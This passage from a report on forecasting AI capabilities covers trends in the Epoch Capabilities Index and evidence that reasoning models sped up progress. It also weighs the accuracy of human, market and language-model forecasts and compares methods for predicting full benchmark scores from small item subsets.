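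The test also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that didn't contain one. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently accelerated should therefore raise that to only about 40% after a positive result, even if the test never misses a real acceleration. On the real data, the test found that the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. The increase was a factor of 1.95, just under the researchers' threshold of 2.

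Epoch AI did a similar analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set records. In the best fit, the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year on 8 April 2024. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

That interval ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, even though the usual explanation is that reasoning models caused the speed-up. The mismatch is probably due to the method, which requires the two lines to meet. If scores jumped suddenly in September 2024, the best-fitting bend would come somewhat earlier.

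A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump. It compared eight curves, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the scores of those released in the next six months, added one more model to the data and repeated the process. They did this for four measures of progress:

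- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that models can complete
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code

Progress on the first three measures had clearly sped up since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The comparison slightly favours this approach, because Epoch AI already knew when reasoning models had arrived and that they were unusually strong. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures. They would give very different forecasts for 2030, and a test of six-month predictions can't show which to believe.

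On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers are harder to check. Any such imbalance carries over to an index, because its makers can include only existing benchmarks, and a field with many benchmarks counts for more.

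Epoch AI updated the separate lines in September 2026 and found that the reasoning frontier had advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The three estimates of the speed-up, all in ECI points a year, are:

| Analysis | Earlier rate | Later rate | Where the rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (converted) | 8 | 16 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8 | 15 | April 2024 |
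| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 | 14 | between non-reasoning and reasoning models |

The estimates agree well, but they are not independent because they rely on many of the same models and benchmarks. The separate lines show a jump of nearly 5 points in September 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extending the non-reasoning line to August 2025 would have given a predicted record of about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150. The paper's backtest from much the same starting point had a smaller error because its line rose more steeply. A forecast based on an index therefore still depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes.

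### The index in November 2026

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the new score is higher than predicted from the earlier trend for reasoning models.

In Epoch AI's September figures, the line predicted a score of about 168 on Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The line was fitted before either model was in the data. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was 6 points above the line and at the upper limit of the interval. None of the 13 models used to fit the line was more than 2.2 points from it. At 14 points a year, the line would not have reached 174 until April 2027. A score of 169, however, was inside the interval throughout September and October.

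The result is weak evidence of a further acceleration, because about one record-setting model in twenty should score above the upper limit even if the trend hasn't changed. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up AI research, but rightly add that the score is only one data point. Two or three more records as far above the line would be much stronger evidence.

Old scores can also change, because each new fit re-estimates every model. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in the September 2026 data. The winner of a bet on which model was better would have changed without a new release. A forecast of the index therefore needs to specify the version of the data as well as the date.

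Uncertainty is also larger for the newest models. The 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in the September data. This is partly because the scale has only two fixed points, at 130 and 150, and any error in its unit grows with distance from them.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method for calculating the index, which gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average, which is too little to explain Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

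### Is one number enough?

The index is based on the assumption that one underlying capability determines a model's results on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that this is false and shows where. Claude models tend to do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The paper also cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which he found that two components, general capability and "Claudiness", explain most of the variation. Claudiness is a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

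Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the assumption on a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. The main analysis covered 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

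When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share (the common variance). Standard rules for deciding how many factors to keep supported only one. The four benchmarks that measure economic tasks, such as professional work and using software tools, did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

The first factor's share may be high partly because the sample mixes old and new models. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will be correlated across a group that spans several years. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so release date could have a large effect on the share or none.

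Zhu then predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven, using either a model's average score on those eleven or its values on three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055 (in units where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1). The reduction was slightly larger for the other eight benchmarks, at 0.048.

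These gains came from linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, the single average predicted better than the factors. The linear methods were more accurate overall, so their result deserves more weight, but the advantage of using several factors is modest and depends on the prediction method.

The two halves of Zhu's study seem to give different answers about whether there is one capability or several because they use different standards. In the first half, a pattern counts as a factor only if it is stronger than those that arise by chance in random data, which is difficult with only 96 configurations. In the second half, it only has to make predictions slightly more accurate, which even a weak pattern can do.

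Zhu's results support using one index to follow the general pace of progress, and also using scores on related benchmarks, if available, to predict a particular benchmark. But Zhu predicted scores for models from the same leaderboard snapshot as those used for fitting, so the study did not test whether the relations between benchmarks hold for later models.

An index value is also hard to translate into practical terms, because the scale has no natural meaning. For a model that scores 190, the equation gives only predicted scores on existing benchmarks, most of which such a model would have saturated. A record score also does not guarantee competence at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models in the title,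 which have the highest scores on its index.

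## How accurate are forecasts made by people and by language models?

People who forecast benchmark scores can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a company's interest in a particular test. In December 2024, the online publication AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 did so. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The results therefore describe people who follow AI closely and expect fast progress, and may not hold for other groups.

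While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised some of the starting scores. The five benchmarks include OSWorld, which consists of simple tasks on a computer, and FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
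| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey's median forecasts had a mean absolute error of 10 points. Predicting no change from the latest scores, including o3's, would have given an error of 30 points. The curves that Pimpale and colleagues fitted in early 2025 were about as accurate as the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much less accurate on RE-Bench.

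Some of the accuracy was luck. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who forecast before o3, and about 10% above it among those who forecast afterwards. OpenAI measured FrontierMath's starting score of 24% itself, whereas Epoch AI, whose results decided the question, never got more than about 18.7% from o3. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting score and outcome come from substantially different tests. The RE-Bench outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score, but nobody tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher.

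### The misses on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Participants who explained their forecasts argued that reasoning models suit programming, that companies tune their models for this benchmark, and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 80.9%. Faulty items are an unlikely explanation, since the models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems. Contamination can't explain the shortfall either, because it raises scores. The miss was small in terms of time, since Claude Mythos Preview passed 88% in April 2026, only about three months after the forecast period ended.

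The median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low, equivalent to about eight of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the few dozen explanations that participants gave. Some participants stressed how hard the tasks were without extrapolating past scores. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because such scores would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks and would bring more scrutiny. These participants may have judged the models' ability correctly and still given a low forecast, because they were predicting what companies would publish.

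The median forecasts implied a rise of about 1.1 logits on each benchmark, from 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 35% on Cybench. The actual rises were 0.5 logits on SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 on Cybench. Applying one rate of progress to both would have produced a large error on at least one, so a more accurate forecast required knowing which benchmark would improve faster.

### What five outcomes can show about skill

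Five outcomes are very little evidence, and these five are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath are closely correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks, probably because all five depend on the same general capability. If 2025 had been a slow year for AI, most of the forecasts would have been too high.

A standard formula shows how much correlation matters. If the errors on n benchmarks all have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is about as informative as

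n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two. The true correlation between the forecast errors is unknown, but any substantial value makes it impossible to tell whether the group was skilled or 2025 simply suited its expectations.

The large number of participants doesn't solve this problem. Many of them gave 80% intervals, and the share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. These shares are close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts, but the 146 valid intervals for SWE-bench Verified all concern the same number. If the record at the end of the year had been 94%, many of them would have missed it together.

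Comparisons between participants are just as uncertain. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher forecasts than people who expected them later. Their benchmark forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third overall, but she reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The ranking covers only about ten questions, so ranking highly is weak evidence of skill at forecasting benchmark scores.

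### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran a second survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. Like the first, it was meant to register forecasts in advance and compare them with events, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. Two of its questions concern measures that have risen quickly this year. One is about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the other is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Both questions will be decided on figures from December 31.

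The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 174 in November. In January, Cotra had forecast 169 by extending the recent trend of 15.5 points a year from the record of 154. Traders on the prediction market Manifold did somewhat better, with a few months' more information. In April 2026, in the market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which copies the survey question, they gave the highest odds, 28%, to 170–175 and 26% to 175–180, the range the record would enter if it rose by one more point.

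Revisions to existing scores could also do that. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, written when GPT-6 Astra led the index, gives the model's score as 166. By November 11, Epoch AI listed it at 169. The question's rules use the latest official scores, so such revisions count. The judge may also adjust or disqualify a score that contamination has raised substantially, so the forecast target depends on both the published score and the model's underlying ability.

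The survey organisers calculate the doubling time from the models that set records in the 12 months up to the latest record. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of those models' time horizons and divide ln 2 by its slope. In March 2026, the odds in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* were spread widely, with 18% on less than 3 months, 18% on 3 to 3.5, 17% on 3.5 to 4 and 17% on 4 to 4.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months for METR's latest measurements.

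The estimated doubling time depends little on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a human. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons were much less certain. If the human times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, but the slope of the trend would stay much the same.

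### Cotra's revision

In February 2026, Cotra, by then at METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the time-horizon forecast she had made a month earlier was already much too conservative. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set her January median above that, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up recently. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

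Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra put little weight on the exact figure. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take a human more than 8 hours, at least some of the time. With ten months of progress left, she no longer thought it plausible that models would fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She now guessed the horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

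So far, the January forecast looks closer to the published number than the revision. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That figure is not strictly comparable with Cotra's guess of 100 hours, because METR used new, harder tasks and her guess was about tasks like those in the old set. Dividing and multiplying 27 hours by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours, still well below 100. Cotra was right in February that progress was faster than the long-run trend, but she may have raised her forecast too far.

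Experts surveyed later in the year were too cautious. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. This horizon is much shorter than the usual one because the model must succeed more often. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so models had already covered over 80% of the rise that experts expected by December.

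### Predicting scores from a description

Language models can also make forecasts, and can produce thousands of them cheaply. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict a score from a written description of a benchmark. The team collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, a language model described the task, data, marking and prompts, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. Other models then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

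GPT-5 was the most accurate forecaster, with a mean absolute error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, compared with 21.4 for always predicting the average score. In a small pilot study, seven PhD students each predicted 20 scores. Their error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average. GPT-5 was more accurate than the students on the same items.

An error of 15 points, twice the survey's miss on SWE-bench Verified, is too large for most of the purposes in this report. Park and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such forecasts, helping researchers screen out ideas for new benchmarks that look much too easy or too hard. When they compared parts of the same benchmark under identical conditions, GPT-5 was clearly better than chance at predicting which part would have the higher score, especially when the gap was large.

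GPT-5 could have remembered some of the older results from its training data, so Park and colleagues looked separately at papers from 2025, published after that data ended. GPT-5's error on these papers was 14.8 points, almost the same as before, while always predicting the average gave an error of 23.0. Memory of published scores therefore can't explain most of GPT-5's accuracy. But the models that took the tests were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which GPT-5's training data covered well. The study shows that a language model can roughly judge how hard a new test will be for a familiar model, though it did not test predictions for new models.

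### The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition

At the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, a competition organised by the Stanford research group AIMS tests finer-grained predictions. Entrants submit a program that predicts whether an AI system will answer each item of a hidden benchmark correctly. A system is a model together with its scaffold and reasoning setting, so one model can appear as several systems.

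AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* sets out the procedure:

1. The platform randomly splits a benchmark's items into two halves, one for learning and one for scoring.
2. The program predicts the system's results on the scoring half before it has seen any of the system's answers.
3. The program goes through the learning half item by item and chooses which results to see, up to a total of 31.
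4. The platform scores its predictions on the same items after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 revealed results.

Each of the six sets of predictions gets a Brier score, and the final score is a weighted average of these scores. The first and last sets count for 10% each and the other four for 20% each. Half the weight therefore falls on predictions made with three or fewer answers, when prior knowledge of the system is most useful.

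Scores in the competition look closer to the 0.25 of a constant 50% guess than one might expect. If a system gets a share a of the items right, and the program predicts the same probability p for every item, its Brier score is on average

a(1 − a) + (p − a)²

If a system gets 80% of the items right, predicting 50% for every item scores 0.25, and predicting 80% for every item scores 0.16. To score below 0.16, the program would have to predict which items the system is more likely to fail.

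Submissions closed on November 20, 2026, and AIMS chooses the teams that will present their work partly on the quality of their code and reports. Two teams have described their entries and their scores in trial runs. The simpler entry comes from Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, who used no language model at all. Their program starts with an average accuracy from public results and gives it the weight of two answers. After n revealed answers, s of them correct, it predicts

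(2m + s) / (2 + n)

where m is the starting average. It scored 0.188 in its one online run. On public benchmarks, however, starting from 50% worked just as well as starting from past averages, with scores of 0.1996 and 0.2003. Nearly all of the improvement over 0.25 came from the revealed answers.

### Starting from a language model's estimate

Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, start from a better guess, which they get from Claude Opus 5.5. They give Claude the AI system's name, developer, release date and settings, and up to eight sample questions. The prompt also includes eight worked examples from public benchmarks to show Claude how accuracy relates to the kind of question. Claude then estimates the share of benchmark questions the system will get right.

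The program moves this estimate q a quarter of the way towards 50%, in case Claude is overconfident:

m = 0.5 + 0.75 × (q − 0.5)

It then combines the result with the revealed answers, counting the estimate as four answers:

prediction = (number correct + 4m) / (number revealed + 4)

Suppose Claude estimates 80%. Then m is 0.725, and 4m is 2.9. If the system actually gets about 60% of the items right, the predictions might develop as follows:

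| Answers revealed | Correct | Prediction | Weight of Claude's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 58.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 55.7% | 57% |
| 7 | 4 | 62.7% | 36% |
| 15 | 9 | 62.6% | 21% |
| 31 | 19 | 62.6% | 11% |

The full program also uses other systems' answers, the similarity between questions, and Claude's ratings of how hard each question is.

Shan and colleagues measured the accuracy of Claude's estimates by calculating how many of a system's own answers would give an equally accurate estimate. On 277 combinations of a system and a benchmark from the competition's public data, the root mean squared error was 17 percentage points for Claude's estimates and 20 for a constant guess of 50%. Claude's estimates were as accurate as estimates from four answers, with a 90% interval of zero to ten. On 400 combinations from benchmarks that the team downloaded after its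 final submission, the errors were 13 and 25 points, and Claude's estimates were as accurate as estimates from eight answers. Such estimates are useful at the start of an evaluation, but running a few more items can easily replace them, especially with methods that choose informative items.

The estimates were much better at ranking systems. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each put 77% to 80% of pairs of systems in the right order on benchmarks and systems from before their training cutoffs. Assuming that the newer system is better gets 64% right, and guessing gets 50%. Benchmarks with many systems count more in these percentages because they contribute more pairs. When each benchmark counts equally, the language models get 71% to 75% right, and assuming that the newer system is better gets 63%.

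On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems, Claude's estimates explained between 50% and 89% of the actual differences in accuracy between systems. Shan and colleagues removed the average error on each benchmark before calculating these percentages, so estimates that were all 10 points too high could still score 100%.

In simulated competition runs, starting from Claude's estimate reduced the Brier score before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.221. After about seven answers, the starting point made almost no difference. In five trial runs on hidden benchmarks, the score before the first answer averaged 0.199, and the estimate was better than a guess of 50% in 33 of 39 cases. But on eight further benchmarks not used in development, starting from the estimate made no measurable difference overall.

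The trial runs can't show which entry is best because each run uses a different sample of systems and benchmarks. Shan and colleagues ran the final version of their program three times and got overall scores of 0.130, 0.164 and 0.181. Earlier versions that used no language model had scored between 0.158 and 0.170. Scores for the same program vary so much between runs that Ergun and colleagues' 0.188, from a single run, is no evidence that their method is worse.

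### Knowledge or recall?

Claude may rank systems correctly because it remembers their scores on the benchmark, knows from other sources how good they are, or picks up clues from their names. Names clearly matter, since Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs of systems correctly when given only the name and the sample questions, almost the same as with the full description. Without the name, developer and release date, its estimates were barely better than always guessing the same score.

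An AI system's name can contain a lot of information, such as a version number, a parameter count or a word like "mini" or "pro". Shan and colleagues fitted a regression to such features, the developer and the release date, and it ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly without a language model. Claude ordered 7 percentage points more of the pairs correctly, so it used other information about the systems as well.

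That extra knowledge may have been recall of scores on the same benchmark. When Shan and colleagues told Claude which benchmark the questions came from, its error fell only from 14.1 to 13.6 points. This small drop is weak evidence against recall, since Claude may already have recognised the benchmark from the sample questions.

The better test uses material that came out after the training cutoff. On eight benchmarks released after Opus 5.5's cutoff in June 2026, Claude ordered only 2 points more pairs correctly than release date did, with a 90% interval from −1 to 6. For new systems, the results varied between language models. The table gives each model's lead over release date in percentage points, with every benchmark counting equally:

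| Language model | Training cutoff | Systems released before it | Systems released after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | +21 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | before the newer systems | +10 | +7 |

The rows for Claude and GPT-6.2 Sol use Epoch AI's public score table, while the row for GPT-4.1 uses other benchmarks, so the sizes of their drops are not directly comparable. Claude's remaining lead came from placing Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems above those of other developers. Within either group, its forecasts were no more accurate than those based on release date. In a pilot with 13 cases, all involving systems released since June 2026, Claude's error was 30 points, compared with 32 for a guess of 50%.

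The drop after the cutoff is what one would expect if Claude had been recalling published results, but it doesn't prove that. The regression on names doesn't use remembered scores, and its accuracy fell by about as much as Claude's on the newer systems, so those systems are also harder to rank for some other reason, perhaps because they are closer together in ability. Claude's accuracy would also fall if it lacked general knowledge of the newer systems' reputations, even if it had never memorised a score on the benchmark. Shan and colleagues' results show that a language model's estimates depend on its having read about the systems, but not exactly what it remembers.

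This also explains why Park and colleagues found no drop after GPT-5's cutoff. Their new benchmarks tested old models, and GPT-5 only had to judge how hard the tasks were. Ranking new systems requires information that isn't in the training data. In Shan and colleagues' study, the best predictor for the newer systems in Epoch AI's table was their published scores on other benchmarks, which ordered 83% of pairs correctly and outperformed the language models.

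## Can a few questions or a few benchmarks predict the full set of scores?

A forecaster who knows some of a model's results can try to infer the rest, either from its answers to part of a benchmark or from its scores on other benchmarks. Full runs take a lot of computation. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives the example of HELM, a large collection of tests that took 4,200 GPU hours for a single 176-billion-parameter model. A developer may also want to test every saved version of a model on dozens of benchmarks during training.

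Methods that use part of a benchmark first choose a subset of its items, then use source models that have answered every item to learn how to predict the full score from answers to the subset. The target model answers only the subset. These methods predict the target model's score on the full benchmark and add no information about its performance on items outside the benchmark.

### Ways to estimate a full score

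The simplest method, which needs no source models, is to run the target model on n random items out of N and report the share it gets right. If the model's score on the full benchmark is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) multiplied by √(1 − n/N), because running all N items would leave no error. For a model that scores 80% on a 500-item benchmark, a sample of 50 items gives a standard error of 5.4 percentage points.

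The anchor points method selects items meant to represent the others. A clustering algorithm groups items that similar sets of source models answered correctly. The target model answers the most central item in each group, and each answer counts in proportion to the group's size. Suppose 100 items fall into groups of 60, 30 and 10. A model that answers the central items of the first and third groups correctly, but misses the second, has an estimated score of 60% + 10% = 70%.

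tinyBenchmarks, a method from 2024, uses item response theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied this theory to whole benchmarks, but here each item has its own curve:

P(model m answers item i correctly) = 1/(1 + e^−(α_i θ_m − β_i))

θ_m is the model's ability, β_i rises with the item's difficulty, and α_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The researcher fits α and β for every item on the source models. The target model's answers to the subset then give an estimate of its θ, and the equation gives its chance of success on each item it hasn't seen. For example, a model with an ability of 1 has chances of 73%, 50% and 12% on items with β of 0, 1 and 3, if α is 1 for all of them.

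The estimate of the full score combines real answers with predicted ones. Suppose a model answers 50 items from a 500-item benchmark and gets 30 right, and its average predicted chance of answering correctly on the other 450 is 45%. The estimate is (30 + 0.45 × 450)/500 = 46.5%. This is lower than the 60% it scored on the subset because the subset was easier than the rest. The main version of tinyBenchmarks, gp-IRT, takes a weighted average of this estimate and one based on anchor points.

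Ridge regression skips the theory and learns a weight for each chosen item:

predicted score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

Each x is 1 if the model got that item right and 0 if it didn't. The procedure picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors on the source models plus a penalty, λ × (w₁² + … + w_n²). The penalty favours small weights, and a larger λ favours them more strongly. It is needed because there are often more items than source models, and then many sets of weights would fit the source models perfectly.

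With three items, a fitted equation might have w₀ = 0.20 and weights of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.30. A model that gets the first and third items right has a predicted score of 75%. One that gets all three right has a predicted score of 90%, the highest the equation can produce.

### Does it matter which items one chooses?

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and ImageNet (50,000 photographs to classify). Each benchmark had complete results for at least 83 models. In their interpolation test, they randomly chose three-quarters of the models as source models and used the rest as targets. Each target model answered 50 items, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

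Averaging 50 random items gave a mean absolute error of 4.8 percentage points, and ridge regression on 50 random items reduced it to 2.9. The average reduction across benchmarks was 37%, compared with 30% for gp-IRT, the best of the earlier methods. Because the regression used randomly chosen items, this result suggests that most of the benefit comes from learning how items relate to the full score.

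Searching for a better subset raised the reduction slightly, from 37% to 42%. The researchers drew 10,000 random subsets, fitted a regression to each and kept the one that predicted best in cross-validation, on source models left out of the fit. Anchor points with simple weights did no better than random sampling, even though the method is designed to choose representative items.

In the paper's results, averaging 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points, worse than the 2.9 from regression on 50 items. This contradicts its claim that plain random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items. Doubling the sample is still a good alternative where running more items is easy, because it gets most of the same improvement without any data on other models.

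Bowyer and colleagues consider item selection more important. They choose items by a standard technique called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If half the source models solve one item and exactly the same models solve a second, the two items share one bit of information, the maximum for two right-or-wrong results. They share none if success on one has no bearing on success on the other.

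The procedure starts with the item that has the most mutual information with the full score. It then repeatedly adds the item with the highest value of

(information shared with the full score) / (average information shared with items already chosen)

An item is useful if it separates good models from bad ones in a way that the items already chosen don't. In practice this favours items of medium difficulty, whereas clustering picks items with a range of difficulty similar to the whole benchmark's.

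They also replace ordinary ridge regression with kernel ridge regression using a quadratic kernel, which accounts for pairs of items. It can learn, for example, that solving two particular items together is more informative about a model than their separate weights would indicate.

The paper reuses the leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues had prepared, but with only 30 source models and with 10% of each benchmark's items. On seven benchmarks, the root mean squared errors for similar models were:

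| Choice of items | Prediction | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Average | 3.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Ridge regression | 2.5 |
| mRMR | Ridge regression | 2.2 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Kernel ridge regression | 2.3 |
| mRMR | Kernel ridge regression | 1.9 |

With the same kind of regression, mRMR reduced the error by 10% to 16% compared with the best of 10,000 random subsets, and it was much faster than the search. But replacing the average with a regression accounts for about two-thirds of the total reduction from 3.5 to 1.9 points. The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Learning to predict the scores reduces the error most, and a good selection method, which Zhang and colleagues didn't include among their 11, reduces it by a smaller amount.

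The gain also depends on the data. With only 15 source models, mRMR couldn't reliably identify informative items, and gp-IRT had the lowest errors. On document summaries, where items are scored on a scale rather than marked right or wrong, mRMR was not consistently better than the random search. In programming tests, Bowyer and colleagues chose items using models' success on a single attempt, then predicted their success within 64 attempts. Regression on anchor points did best with the larger subsets, perhaps because an item that is moderately hard to solve in one attempt is easy to solve in 64.

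### Why the predictions fail for stronger models

In all of these results, the target models were drawn from the same group as the source models. A new frontier model, however, may be stronger than every model already measured. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by using the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

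| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Ridge regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on best of 10,000 subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points with simple weights | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression went from one of the best methods to one of the worst. Its error was about three times that of a simple average, which was unaffected because it uses no source models.

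One cause is that the regression allows for luck. Suppose the source models' full scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a model that scores 40%, the luck of the draw in a 50-item sample has a standard deviation of 6.9 points. A source model that gets 55% on the sample has probably been lucky, so the best prediction lies between 40% and 55%. If the regression used only the model's average on the sample, its slope would be the variance of real differences divided by the total variance:

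10² / (10² + 6.9²) = 0.68

predicted score = 40% + 0.68 × (sample average − 40%)

This adjustment for mean reversion is correct for models similar to the source models. For a much stronger model with a full score of 80%, the sample average will also be around 80%, but the equation predicts 67%. The regression wrongly attributes a third of the model's lead to luck when the lead comes from the model's ability.

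Luck isn't the only problem. If it were, a sample of 200 items would give a slope of 0.89 and reduce the error for this model from 13 points to about 4. In the real experiment, going from 50 to 200 items reduced ridge regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points.

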